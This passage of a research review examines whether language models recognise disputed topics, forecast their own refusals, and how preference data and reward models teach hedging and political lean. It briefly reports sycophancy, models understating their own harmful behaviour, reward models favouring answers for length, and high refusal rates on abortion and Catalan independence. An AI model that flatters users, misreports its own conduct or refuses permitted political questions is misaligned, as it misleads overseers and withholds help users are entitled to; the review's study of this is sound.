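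The answerers' neutrality is also open to doubt. In a preliminary trial, GPT-4o often picked a side when the prompt did not offer a neutral option, so some of the neutral answers may have come from the prompt rather than from the model recognising disagreement. The benchmark also has no settled questions for comparison, and many of its questions are not controversial but uncertain, such as whether there are parallel universes, or matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The experiment does show that a model can call a question debatable in one role and choose a side in another. This matters because developers increasingly use models in place of human raters.

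### Inconsistency as an indirect sign

Another approach is to look for signs of disagreement in a model's own answers, without asking the model whether people disagree. Moore, Deshpande and Yang asked models several related questions on each topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. They call a model topic-consistent if its answers all take the same side. Their dataset has about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, counting translations.

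For each question, they recorded the probabilities a model gave to supporting and opposing the topic, then measured how far these moved from one question to the next. A score of 0 means the probabilities never changed. With two possible answers, switching completely from one side to the other scores about 0.46.

Chat models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was more than twice as topic-consistent on them as on controversial ones. GPT-4o had the smallest gap, at about 17 per cent. Llama 3's inconsistency score was about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to a complete reversal, and 0 on women's rights. Consistency also varied a good deal from topic to topic among the 84 people who answered the same kind of questions. Their average inconsistency on controversial American topics was 0.29, compared with 0.19 for Llama 3.

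The wording of the questions could account for part of the gap. Among the American questions in English, "yes" meant support for the topic in 94 per cent of the uncontroversial ones but 65 per cent of the controversial ones. A model with a slight bias towards answering "yes" would therefore look consistent on national parks and inconsistent on euthanasia, regardless of what it had learned about either topic.

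Even if a model's answers vary more with wording on controversial topics, the model need not be judging that those topics are disputed. Suppose that most training texts discussing whether euthanasia is "morally acceptable" defend it, while texts about whether to "legalise" it more often focus on the risk of abuse. A model trained on them would lean towards yes on the first question and no on the second. Almost every text about national parks approves of them, so the wording of a question about parks would hardly matter. An observer could infer from the euthanasia answers that people disagree, but the model could produce those answers without representing that disagreement.

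Base models don't show the pattern, which complicates this explanation because they learn from the same divided text. Moore and colleagues found that base models were about equally consistent on every topic, with scores for the base version of Llama 3 ranging only from 0.07 to 0.20. The researchers could not examine the chat models' fine-tuning data and left the cause open.

Fine-tuning may amplify a faint division in the base model. If a base model gives supporting euthanasia a probability of 55 per cent under one wording and 45 per cent under another, its preferred answer flips but its inconsistency score barely rises above 0. If fine-tuning pushes probabilities towards the extremes, so that these figures become 95 and 5 per cent, the score becomes large. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would reconcile the two results without assuming that chat models had learned to identify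 disputes.

Inconsistency would be an unreliable sign of controversy in any case, because a model's answers can consistently favour one side of a question that divides the public. Llama 3's answers on women's rights were entirely consistent, even though the subject was on the list of controversial topics.

### Recognition from keywords

Direct labels are easier to interpret than inconsistency, but a model can label a topic correctly from its keywords. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025) describes a text classifier trained on Wikipedia data from 2019. It gives a controversy score of 96 per cent to a post asking whether the law should limit abortion to the first 12 to 15 weeks. It also rates the January 2021 riot at the United States Capitol as highly controversial, although its training data predate the riot. Words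 such as "abortion" and "riot" could be enough to produce both results, even if the classifier has learned nothing about who disagrees or why.

A chat model could sort most of DELPHI in the same way, by separating questions that mention God or guns from questions about pumps. Keywords would be less help with harder items, such as "Abortion law varies by state", which is an undisputed statement about a disputed topic, or Wikipedia's list of wrestling employees, which people dispute even though the topic sounds uncontroversial. Unless a test contains many items like these, a model that has learned which words tend to appear in arguments can score as well as one that can tell what people are arguing about.

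## Whether a model can predict its own refusals

A model that labels a topic as disputed may still be unable to predict how it will respond when a user raises it. Gondil tested this by asking four models to predict whether they would refuse requests ranging from safe to clearly harmful, then giving them the same requests in fresh conversations. Fresh conversations were needed because a model might act to match a prediction that was still in its context.

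Gondil used 300 requests, split evenly across ten topics: weapons, drugs, hacking, self-harm, hate speech, fraud, privacy, illegal activities, manipulation and violence. Each topic had five clearly safe requests, five edgy but benign ones, ten borderline, five likely harmful and five clearly harmful. Each request came in three wordings, so three of the models made 900 forecasts each, and Llama 3.1 405B made 1,070. The models also rated their confidence and the harmfulness of the request from 1 to 5. An automated classifier sorted the answers into full refusals, partial refusals, partial compliance and full compliance, and Gondil counted the first two as refusals.

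The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts, first overall and then by how often the model refused the different wordings of a request.

| Requests | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Refused 0–20% of the time | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| Refused 20–40% | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| Refused 60–80% | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
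| Refused 80–100% | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |

Accuracy fell sharply where behaviour varied, but the figures in the middle rows are better than they look. If a model refuses only one or two of three wordings of a request, making the same forecast for all three can be right at most 67 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 did about that well. The two Claude models did better, so their forecasts must sometimes have changed correctly with the wording.

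The small number of wordings also undermines Gondil's conclusion that models switch abruptly from complying to refusing. Gondil's evidence is that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 per cent, but three attempts can only give a rate of 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent.

Accuracy also varied by topic. Both Claude models predicted their behaviour almost perfectly on hate speech (98.9 per cent or better). On weapons, the models' accuracies ranged from 85.6 to 91.9 per cent. The paper calls this the hardest topic for every model, but GPT-5.2 was less accurate on hate speech (82.2 per cent) and fraud (84.4 per cent).

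### Discrimination and bias

Accuracy mixes up two things: how well a model separates the requests it will refuse from those it will answer, and how readily it forecasts a refusal in the first place. Gondil separates them with two measures from signal detection theory. The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model forecast. The false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly forecast a refusal. Sensitivity, written d′, and bias, written c, are then

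d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50 per cent, positive above that and negative below.

Suppose a model forecasts 95 per cent of its refusals and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the requests it answers. Since z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.10) is −1.282, d′ is 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93, and c is −½ × (1.645 − 1.282), or about −0.18. The negative c means the model leans slightly towards forecasting refusal. A model that forecast refusal for every request would have a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100 per cent, so it would show no sensitivity.

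| Model | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |

Llama separated the two kinds of request about as well as Sonnet 4.5 did, yet its accuracy was almost 16 points lower. It forecast nearly all of its refusals, but it also forecast refusal for 31 per cent of the requests that it consistently answered. Anyone relying on Llama's forecasts could trust "I will answer" almost completely and "I will refuse" much less. (Llama's figures do not quite fit together. Its d′ and c imply a false alarm rate of about 22 per cent. With 31 per cent, d′ would be nearer 3.0, which is still well above GPT-5.2's.)

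The table also complicates Gondil's claim that introspection improved from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. The newer model was more accurate, but its sensitivity was slightly lower. Its accuracy rose mainly because it raised fewer false alarms, which helps accuracy in a collection where most requests get an answer.

Gondil further reports that sensitivity (d′) drops by 40 to 75 per cent where a model's behaviour varies. The comparison is unsound because the drop mostly reflects Gondil's correction for extreme rates, though accuracy does fall. If a model answered every request in a group, it had no refusals to predict, so the group has no hit rate and the correction fills in 50 per cent. For GPT-5.2 on safe requests, combining that 50 per cent with its 3.6 per cent false alarm rate gives almost exactly the reported d′ of 1.78.

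### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of forecasts with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. If a model is 90 per cent confident in each of 100 forecasts and 80 prove correct, the error is 0.10. The measured error was 0.017 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.048 for Sonnet 4, 0.095 for GPT-5.2 and 0.216 for Llama. Gondil does not explain how ratings from 1 to 5 were converted to probabilities, so the raw accuracies are easier to interpret.

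Sonnet 4.5 gave 85 per cent of its forecasts the top confidence rating, and 98.3 per cent of those were correct. Only about 80 per cent of its other forecasts were correct, so a lower rating from this model was a useful warning. GPT-5.2 gave the top rating to 87 per cent of all its forecasts and to 80 per cent of its wrong ones, so its ratings were little help in predicting which forecasts would be wrong. Llama was correct less often when it gave the top rating (76 per cent) than when it gave a lower one (about 94 per cent).

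### Whether the forecasts reflect self-knowledge

A crude rule would have predicted Sonnet 4's refusals about as well as Sonnet 4 did. Gondil reports that the model refused 0.3 per cent of borderline requests and 57 per cent of likely harmful ones. Suppose it also refused every clearly harmful request and answered everything in the two mildest bands. A rule that predicted refusal for the two most harmful bands and compliance for the other three would then have been wrong about 65 times in 900, an accuracy of about 93 per cent. Devising that rule would require knowing roughly which kinds of request chat models refuse, but nothing about Sonnet 4 in particular.

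Measured accuracy also depends heavily on the definition of refusal. Claude and GPT often declined one part of a request and helped with another. When Gondil counted only full refusals, accuracy fell by 15 to 32 points for these models, and GPT-5.2 dropped to 56.8 per cent, below Llama's 79.7. Gondil had asked the models only whether they would refuse, without saying whether partial help counted. This ambiguity would be a bigger problem for disputed topics, where a model is more likely to hedge than to decline outright. The classifier is another weak point. Gondil checked 100 of its labels and reports full agreement on clearly safe requests, but says that cases near the boundary still need human evaluation.

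The experiment, reported in a single-author preprint, also had no second model predicting the first one's refusals, so it cannot show privileged access, which is knowledge a model has of itself that another model could not get by observing its behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains the idea with hunger. You know you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people must infer it from your expression or from what you tell them.

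An accurate self-report can come from ordinary inference rather than introspection, the direct examination of one's own states. For example, some models can identify their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choice is, after writing a sentence. But a model asked for a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature, so it may only be judging the style of the request or the text, which any reader could do. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore argues that a model should get credit for introspection only if it is more accurate than another model given the same prompt and sentence.

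### The cross-prediction control

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, applied this standard to forecasts of behaviour. They fine-tuned one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then forecast what the first model would do on new kinds of task. If the first model relies only on its training examples, it should have no consistent advantage, because the second has seen equivalent ones. The team ran each comparison in both directions, so that a model could not win simply by being more capable.

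The questions concerned simple properties of an answer, such as its second character, whether a number would be odd or even, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. Before training, the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 per cent accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 per cent. More examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

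In another test, the team changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it about the change. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. This result is hard to explain if the model had only memorised facts about itself.

The advantage disappeared for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, for example by changing an answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own sycophantic behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5 per cent accuracy. Without that comparison, Llama's result would have looked like self-knowledge. Gondil's accuracies may not reflect self-knowledge either.

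Models also failed to forecast properties of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by working out its answer internally and then reading off the property. That could work for a single word but not for a whole review. If they are right, a flat refusal might be among the easier things to forecast, because it usually shows in the first few words. It might be harder to forecast whether an answer on abortion will be balanced, because that depends on several paragraphs the model has not yet written.

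### Later evidence on privileged access

Newer studies disagree. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether models can predict how editing a prompt would change their behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma misstated the range of a computer function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the function's inputs, "max" and "min", were renamed. The team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on nearly 24,000 questions about how such edits would change the behaviour of one of the two models, then did the same for the other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it.

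Li and colleagues had found a self-prediction advantage with the same two models in a narrower test, where the only edit was to remove a hint about the answer. Karvonen and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it may need more training to appear across a wider range of questions.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models did certain things in different situations, then had the models estimate those rates rather than predict their response to a single prompt. One of the nine evaluations measured how often a model abandons a correct exam answer under pressure in each subject. Given only a description of the situation, Llama 3.3 70B estimated 0 per cent for every subject. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates across the evaluations. In its first three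 rows, the models had seen the exact test questions.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (averaged) | 0.53 |

Averaging removes noise, which gives the last two rows an advantage unrelated to self-knowledge. A fairer comparison correlates each model's answers with its own behaviour and then with every other model's. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively, so the answers reflect very little, if any, knowledge specific to the model. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were among the twelve entries, were not detectably better at predicting themselves than small models, though the uncertainty is too large to rule out a modest improvement.

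Blandfort and Pawar also found that models understated their own harmful behaviour compared with their estimates for AI agents in general. A similar bias could explain some of the errors in Gondil's study, since a model looks better if it predicts that it will refuse a dubious request. Sonnet 4 and Llama did lean towards predicting refusal, but GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 leaned slightly the other way. Claude Sonnet 5, with its reasoning mode turned off, refused to answer one of the self-prediction questions.

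Other researchers report privileged access in recent models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims it for frontier models on a benchmark designed to separate self-knowledge from outside inference, but notes that performance does not transfer easily between tasks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave a predictor either a model's own explanation of its answer or an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its further behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that explanations carry information about the model that wrote them. But the model explained itself after answering, which makes the task easier than forecasting a refusal in advance.

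Models can also report tendencies that common sense would not reveal. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to give randomly chosen weights to different attributes when making choices. The weights the models reported had a correlation of about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices, compared with close to 0 for models without the fine-tuning. According to the review, fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the preferences, which the model then retrieved without observing its own decisions.

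*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes self-prediction from introspective awareness. It accepts that models predict themselves better than other models do, and attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned, but does not regard this as awareness of their own processing. The paper also tests introspection directly, by inserting the internal pattern for a concept into a model and asking whether it notices anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts that, with the pattern for text in capitals inserted, the model could report an overly intense, "high-volume" concept. A model that can detect an inserted pattern may still not be able to predict its own refusals. The same survey cites a study in which models' grammar judgements tracked their own word probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities,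 and it calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

On balance, the evidence for privileged access is strongest for short answers and answers already given, and weak for general tendencies, such as how often a model gives in to pressure. A refusal resembles both cases, because the model makes it at the start of one answer but follows a policy that other models largely share.

### Forecasts about disputed topics

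Harmful requests are a poor test of self-knowledge because chat models mostly agree on the extreme cases. They differ much more on political questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports how often six systems refused in conversations about two disputes.

| System | Abortion | Catalan independence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 35% |
| Mistral | 78% | 75% |
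| Grok | 85% | 70% |
| Claude | 92% | 96% |
| Gemma | 100% | 100% |

Someone who assumed that AI assistants decline such questions would predict Claude's and Gemma's behavior well but GPT's badly. DeepSeek refused more than twice as often on abortion as on Catalonia, so even someone who knew how cautious it was in general would need to know how it treated each topic.

Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) came closest to a self-prediction test on such topics in *Think Again!*, an IBM study of ten models. They asked each model 12 to 38 questions on each of 20 subjects, including abortion, immigration and free speech, and worked out which way its answers leaned. For subjects with two opposing sides, they also asked the model directly which side it aligned with more. The models often described themselves as less partisan than their answers were, and in particular understated how progressive they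 were.

A model may have learned to profess neutrality when asked about its politics in general, yet still choose an option on a specific question about surrogacy. But Kour and colleagues asked models to describe themselves, not to predict particular answers, and measured which side a model takes rather than whether it refuses. They also had no second model predict the first one's leanings. They generated the questions with Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models they tested, and did not have experts or human respondents check the questions for balance.

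The large differences between systems would make a proper test fairly easy. Researchers could ask GPT and Claude to forecast their own and each other's refusals on abortion, then compare the forecasts with how each model responds in new conversations. If both models rely on the same general idea of how AI assistants behave, all four forecasts should be similar, and at least one model should be badly wrong about itself.

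## What human preference data teach about controversy

In the conversations about abortion, GPT rarely refused and Gemma always did, so some difference in their training or system prompts must have led them to treat the topic differently. Developers need not have labelled abortion as controversial, because ordinary ratings can teach a model to hedge on some topics and answer plainly on others even if no rater thinks about controversy.

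### Hedging without a label

As an invented example, suppose that raters score political answers from 1 to 5. Each rater gives 5 to an answer that argues for their own side, 1 to an answer that argues for the other side, and 3.5 to a balanced answer. If a share *p* of the raters is on the larger side, that side's answer averages 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. The balanced answer averages 3.5 regardless of *p*.

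| Split among raters | Majority's answer | Minority's answer | Balanced answer | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | Balanced |
| 60–40 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 | Balanced |
| 62.5–37.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Tie |
| 70–30 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.5 | Majority's |
| 100–0 | 5.0 | – | 3.5 | Majority's |

The last row covers questions such as the boiling point of water, where everyone gives the plain answer a 5. A reward model trained on these scores would favour balanced answers on topics that split the raters evenly and plain answers on topics where the raters agree. The chat model would then learn to hedge on the first kind of topic and not the second, although nobody had marked either as controversial.

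What the model learned would depend on these raters. At the switching point of 62.5 per cent, contention among them is 4 × 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.94, so the balanced answer scores higher only when they are close to evenly divided. If a question splits the public 50–50 but the raters 75–25, the majority's answer averages 4 among the raters and beats the balanced one, though it would average 3 among the public. A developer could not detect this difference from the scores alone.

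The switching point also depends on how much raters like balance. If they gave a balanced answer 3, it would never win outright, and if they gave it 4, it would win until the majority reached 75 per cent. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites a user study in which people preferred more neutral answers. If raters preferred a balanced answer to one that took their own side, it would win on every political topic, and the scores would no longer show which topics divide people.

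Averaged scores favour balance more than votes do. A rater who only picks the better of two answers will choose their own side's answer over the balanced one, and the balanced one over the other side's. If raters are split 50–50, the balanced answer ties with each one-sided answer. If they are split 51–49, it loses to the majority's answer by 51 votes to 49. Votes don't record how strongly raters prefer an answer, and raters in this example prefer their own side to balance by 1.5 points but prefer balance to the other side by 2.5. A developer who collects only votes, from raters who follow their convictions, should not expect their disagreement to teach a model to hedge.

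### From votes to rewards

Reward models often learn from votes, so developers need a way to turn votes into scores. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and P is the probability that a rater prefers A. If the rewards are equal, P is 50 per cent. Only the gap between them matters, so adding 10 to every reward would not change P. The gap, r_A − r_B, equals ln(P / (1 − P)). If 55 per cent of raters prefer A, the gap is 0.20, and if 95 per cent prefer A, it is 2.94.

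Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If the records include every vote, a 55–45 split pulls the gap between the two answers' scores towards 0.20, and a 95–5 split pulls it towards 2.94. But developers commonly record only the majority's choice for each pair, so the training data don't show that one vote was nearly tied and the other nearly unanimous.

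A small gap is ambiguous even if the developer keeps every vote. Ten raters who see no difference between two pancake recipes will choose roughly at random and split about evenly. Ten raters with strong views on abortion may also split evenly between two answers that take opposite sides. The formula assigns both pairs a gap near 0, and a mean rating has the same weakness.

### What raters disagree about

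In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined how often human raters disagree, and why. They obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets whose earlier releases gave only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four raters compared each pair, either declaring a tie or recording a slight or significant preference. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in score. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

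Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of answers as split if raters disagreed about which was better, unless all the preferences were slight. Raters split on 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. One dissenter is enough to split a pair, so these figures include many pairs with a clear majority. When the definition required at least one rater to significantly prefer each answer, the shares were 11 per cent in MultiPref and 15 per cent in HelpSteer2.

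The team then labelled samples of the split pairs by cause. A pair could have several causes, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same pairs independently.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
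| Errors | 14% | 24% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

The list does not include political conviction. In one typical case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Disagreements over refusals come closest to what this report means by controversy. When one user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the United States government, one answer declined and the other embraced the idea. Another user asked why Latinos are privileged. Both answers objected to the question, and raters disagreed about which objection was better.

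Disagreement among raters is therefore poor evidence that a topic is disputed. A reward model that detected this disagreement perfectly would flag both the necklace question and the question about overthrowing the government.

Style can also influence how a reward model scores answers on disputed topics. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train several reward models. Certain surface features were more common in the answers people had chosen, and the models often relied on those features more than people did. A balanced answer on abortion has to describe at least two positions, so it is often longer than a one-sided answer. A reward model could favour it for its length alone, and a chat model trained with that reward model would look careful about controversy.

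### Decisive rewards for divided raters

Ideally, a reward model would score two answers far apart when raters agree on which is better and close together when they split. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models built on Llama 3 8B do this. They trained some on majority labels and others on every rater's label, then tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

The models favoured one answer about as strongly on split pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every label lowered their confidence, but not specifically where raters disagreed. On MultiPref pairs with high agreement, for example, the average probability that a model assigned to its favoured answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67. The formula seems to imply a clearer difference between split and agreed pairs, since a 50–50 vote should pull two rewards together. The difference is small possibly because a reward model has to estimate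 the reward of a new answer from features such as length. If longer answers win on average in training, the model will give the longer answer a higher reward even on a pair where raters disagree because of length.

The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the models could pick out the split pairs. AUROC is the chance that the model's signal of division is stronger for a randomly chosen split pair than for a randomly chosen agreed pair, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The 75 per cent calculated earlier for GPT-3.5's controversy scores is the same measure on a different task. For an ordinary reward model, a smaller gap between the two answers' rewards counts as a stronger signal. Accuracy in the table is how often the model gave the higher reward to the answer a rater preferred.

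| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution of scores | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Both Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than guessing. Two much larger reward models tested on MultiPref, Skywork (0.494) and Nemotron (0.400), also did worse than guessing. Nemotron, with 70 billion parameters, tended to show larger gaps where raters disagreed than where they agreed.

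The last two rows show distributional reward models, which predict a spread of rewards for each answer instead of one number. The mean-and-variance model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer's reward. The difference between two answers' rewards has a mean of μ_A − μ_B and a variance of σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B, where the correlation ρ allows for raters judging similar answers alike. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction counts as a slight preference, and anything larger counts as a significant preference. Training brings the predicted share of each label close to the share of raters who chose it.

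This separates the pancake recipes from the answers on abortion. Suppose the mean difference in reward between the two answers in each pair is 0. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.4, the model predicts that 79 per cent of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If it is 2, the model predicts about 20 per cent ties and 23 per cent significant preferences in each direction.

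The other distributional model predicts what share of raters will give an answer each score from 1 to 5. Its measure of division is the predicted share of 1s multiplied by that of 5s. This product peaks at 0.25, when half the raters give 1 and half give 5, and is 0 if everyone gives 3. Of all the signals in the experiment, it is the closest to the definition of a controversial answer, because it is high only when the model predicts both strong acceptance and strong rejection of the same answer.

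On each dataset, the better distributional model improved AUROC by about 0.16 over the ordinary reward models trained on the same data, with little or no loss of accuracy. (Compared with Skywork, the gain on MultiPref was only 0.12.) Even so, a model with an AUROC of 0.648 ranks a split pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order about 35 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also used the score-distribution model to find divisive requests in WildBench, a collection of real user requests for testing chat models. Of the 50 requests it rated most divisive, 21 were ones that some chat models complied with and others refused, and eight were unclear. The score-distribution model had evidently learned something about refusals from raters' scores alone. It predicts whether an answer will divide raters, but not who will be on each side. They suggest using such predictions to remove divisive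 examples from training or handle them separately, but they didn't train a chat model this way.

### Who the raters were and what they were told

Raters don't always judge by their own taste or convictions, because developers give them instructions. HelpSteer2's raters had to score overall helpfulness. In 2023 OpenAI told its reviewers not to favour any political group. According to Kopytoff, the guidelines called for ChatGPT to answer questions about subjects like racism by presenting other people's viewpoints rather than judging "one group as good or bad".

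Such an instruction changes what the scores mean. In the invented example, a rater who follows it might give the balanced answer 5 and each one-sided answer 2. The balanced answer then wins whether the raters' own opinions split 50–50 or 90–10. It also wins a straight vote, which it could not do when raters scored by their own opinions.

When raters are told to prefer balanced answers on controversial topics, their judgement about which topics are controversial matters more than their disagreement about the topics themselves. A rater comparing two answers on human evolution should choose the balanced one if the topic counts as controversial and the plain one if it doesn't. The preference data record only the choice, so the reward model has to infer from many such choices which topics the raters regarded as disputed. The data therefore label controversy only implicitly, and two raters who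 disagree about which topics are controversial will produce conflicting examples.

OpenAI tried to reduce such differences by holding weekly meetings where reviewers could raise questions. It also promised clearer instructions on controversial figures and themes, and called any political biases that still emerged "bugs, not features". It acknowledged that the make-up of its reviewer group could be a source of bias, and said it was working to share aggregated demographic information about them.

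The instructions later became more detailed, but raters still had to use judgement. In May 2024 OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, partly to guide the people who label its data, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Reveals Internal Rules for ChatGPT* (2024). OpenAI (2024) wrote in the draft that fixed rules "simply aren't the right tool" for deciding how to approach questions about controversial topics. Developers can also replace raters with a model that applies written rules, but the model then has to make the same judgements.

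### Political lean in reward models

If raters lean to one side politically and judge answers by their own convictions, the reward model should lean the same way. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three open reward models trained on standard preference data. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher rewards on average. The larger models favored them more strongly, though the models also differed in training data and methods.

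The left lean was especially strong on climate change but reversed on taxation, where right-leaning statements scored slightly higher. Training a chat model with such rewards could push it left on one issue and right on another, which is one of several possible causes of unequal treatment.

Raters' politics can't be the whole explanation, because a similar lean appeared in reward models trained without preference data. Fulay and colleagues trained models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, including science questions and obvious facts. They first removed the little political content they found (about 2 per cent of one collection and less than 1 per cent of the others). In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model still gave left-leaning statements higher rewards. The researchers suspected that false statements and right-leaning ones might share a stylistic feature,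 such as more negative words. A simple model that used only short word sequences supported this for only one of the four collections.

Pretraining is another possible source of the lean, since developers build a reward model by training a language model further. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading open reward models and found that the values they reward differ significantly depending on the language model each was built on. Changing the raters would not necessarily remove a lean that began in pretraining. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every collection they examined. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 in the pretraining collections and about 4.5 in Olmo 3's preference data. But few of the preference documents leaned either way, and the ratio doesn't compare preferred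 answers with rejected ones, which is the comparison preference training uses.

Newer work mostly agrees on the direction. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, tested two reward models and four chat models acting as judges, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models compared pairs of answers to real users' questions, which GPT-4o had written to reflect opposite responses to an item in the World Values Survey. All six tended to favour answers that gave less importance to God, national pride and respect for authority. They also favoured more liberal positions on abortion and homosexuality overall, though they differed more from one another on these subjects than on most. The abortion result is hard to interpret because the alternative to a one-sided answer was sometimes a more neutral one. A model's choice in those pairs could reflect its political lean, a preference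 for neutral answers, or both.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with a left lean. Elle gave seven open reward models 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and converted each model's rewards for the options into percentages, as if the model were a population answering the survey. Of 60 groups of Americans, the models' answers were closest to those of people from the South and people with less formal education, and further from those of groups with more extreme political views.

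The two results may be compatible, because the tests measure different things. Fulay and colleagues compared the rewards of two opposed statements, so even a small but regular difference counts as a lean. Elle compared whole distributions of answers. If a reward model gives all the options nearly equal rewards, its percentages will also be nearly equal, and they will be closest to those of whichever group is most divided. Closeness to a group may therefore reflect nearly equal rewards rather than shared opinions. Elle's models are also fairly old, as most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024.

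An overall lean can hide opposite leans on particular subjects. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found this when they tested 27 reward models for social stereotypes in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. Leading models gave higher rewards to sentences that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but also to sentences that matched stereotypes about gender and profession. Averaged together, these tendencies could come out near zero and look like neutrality.

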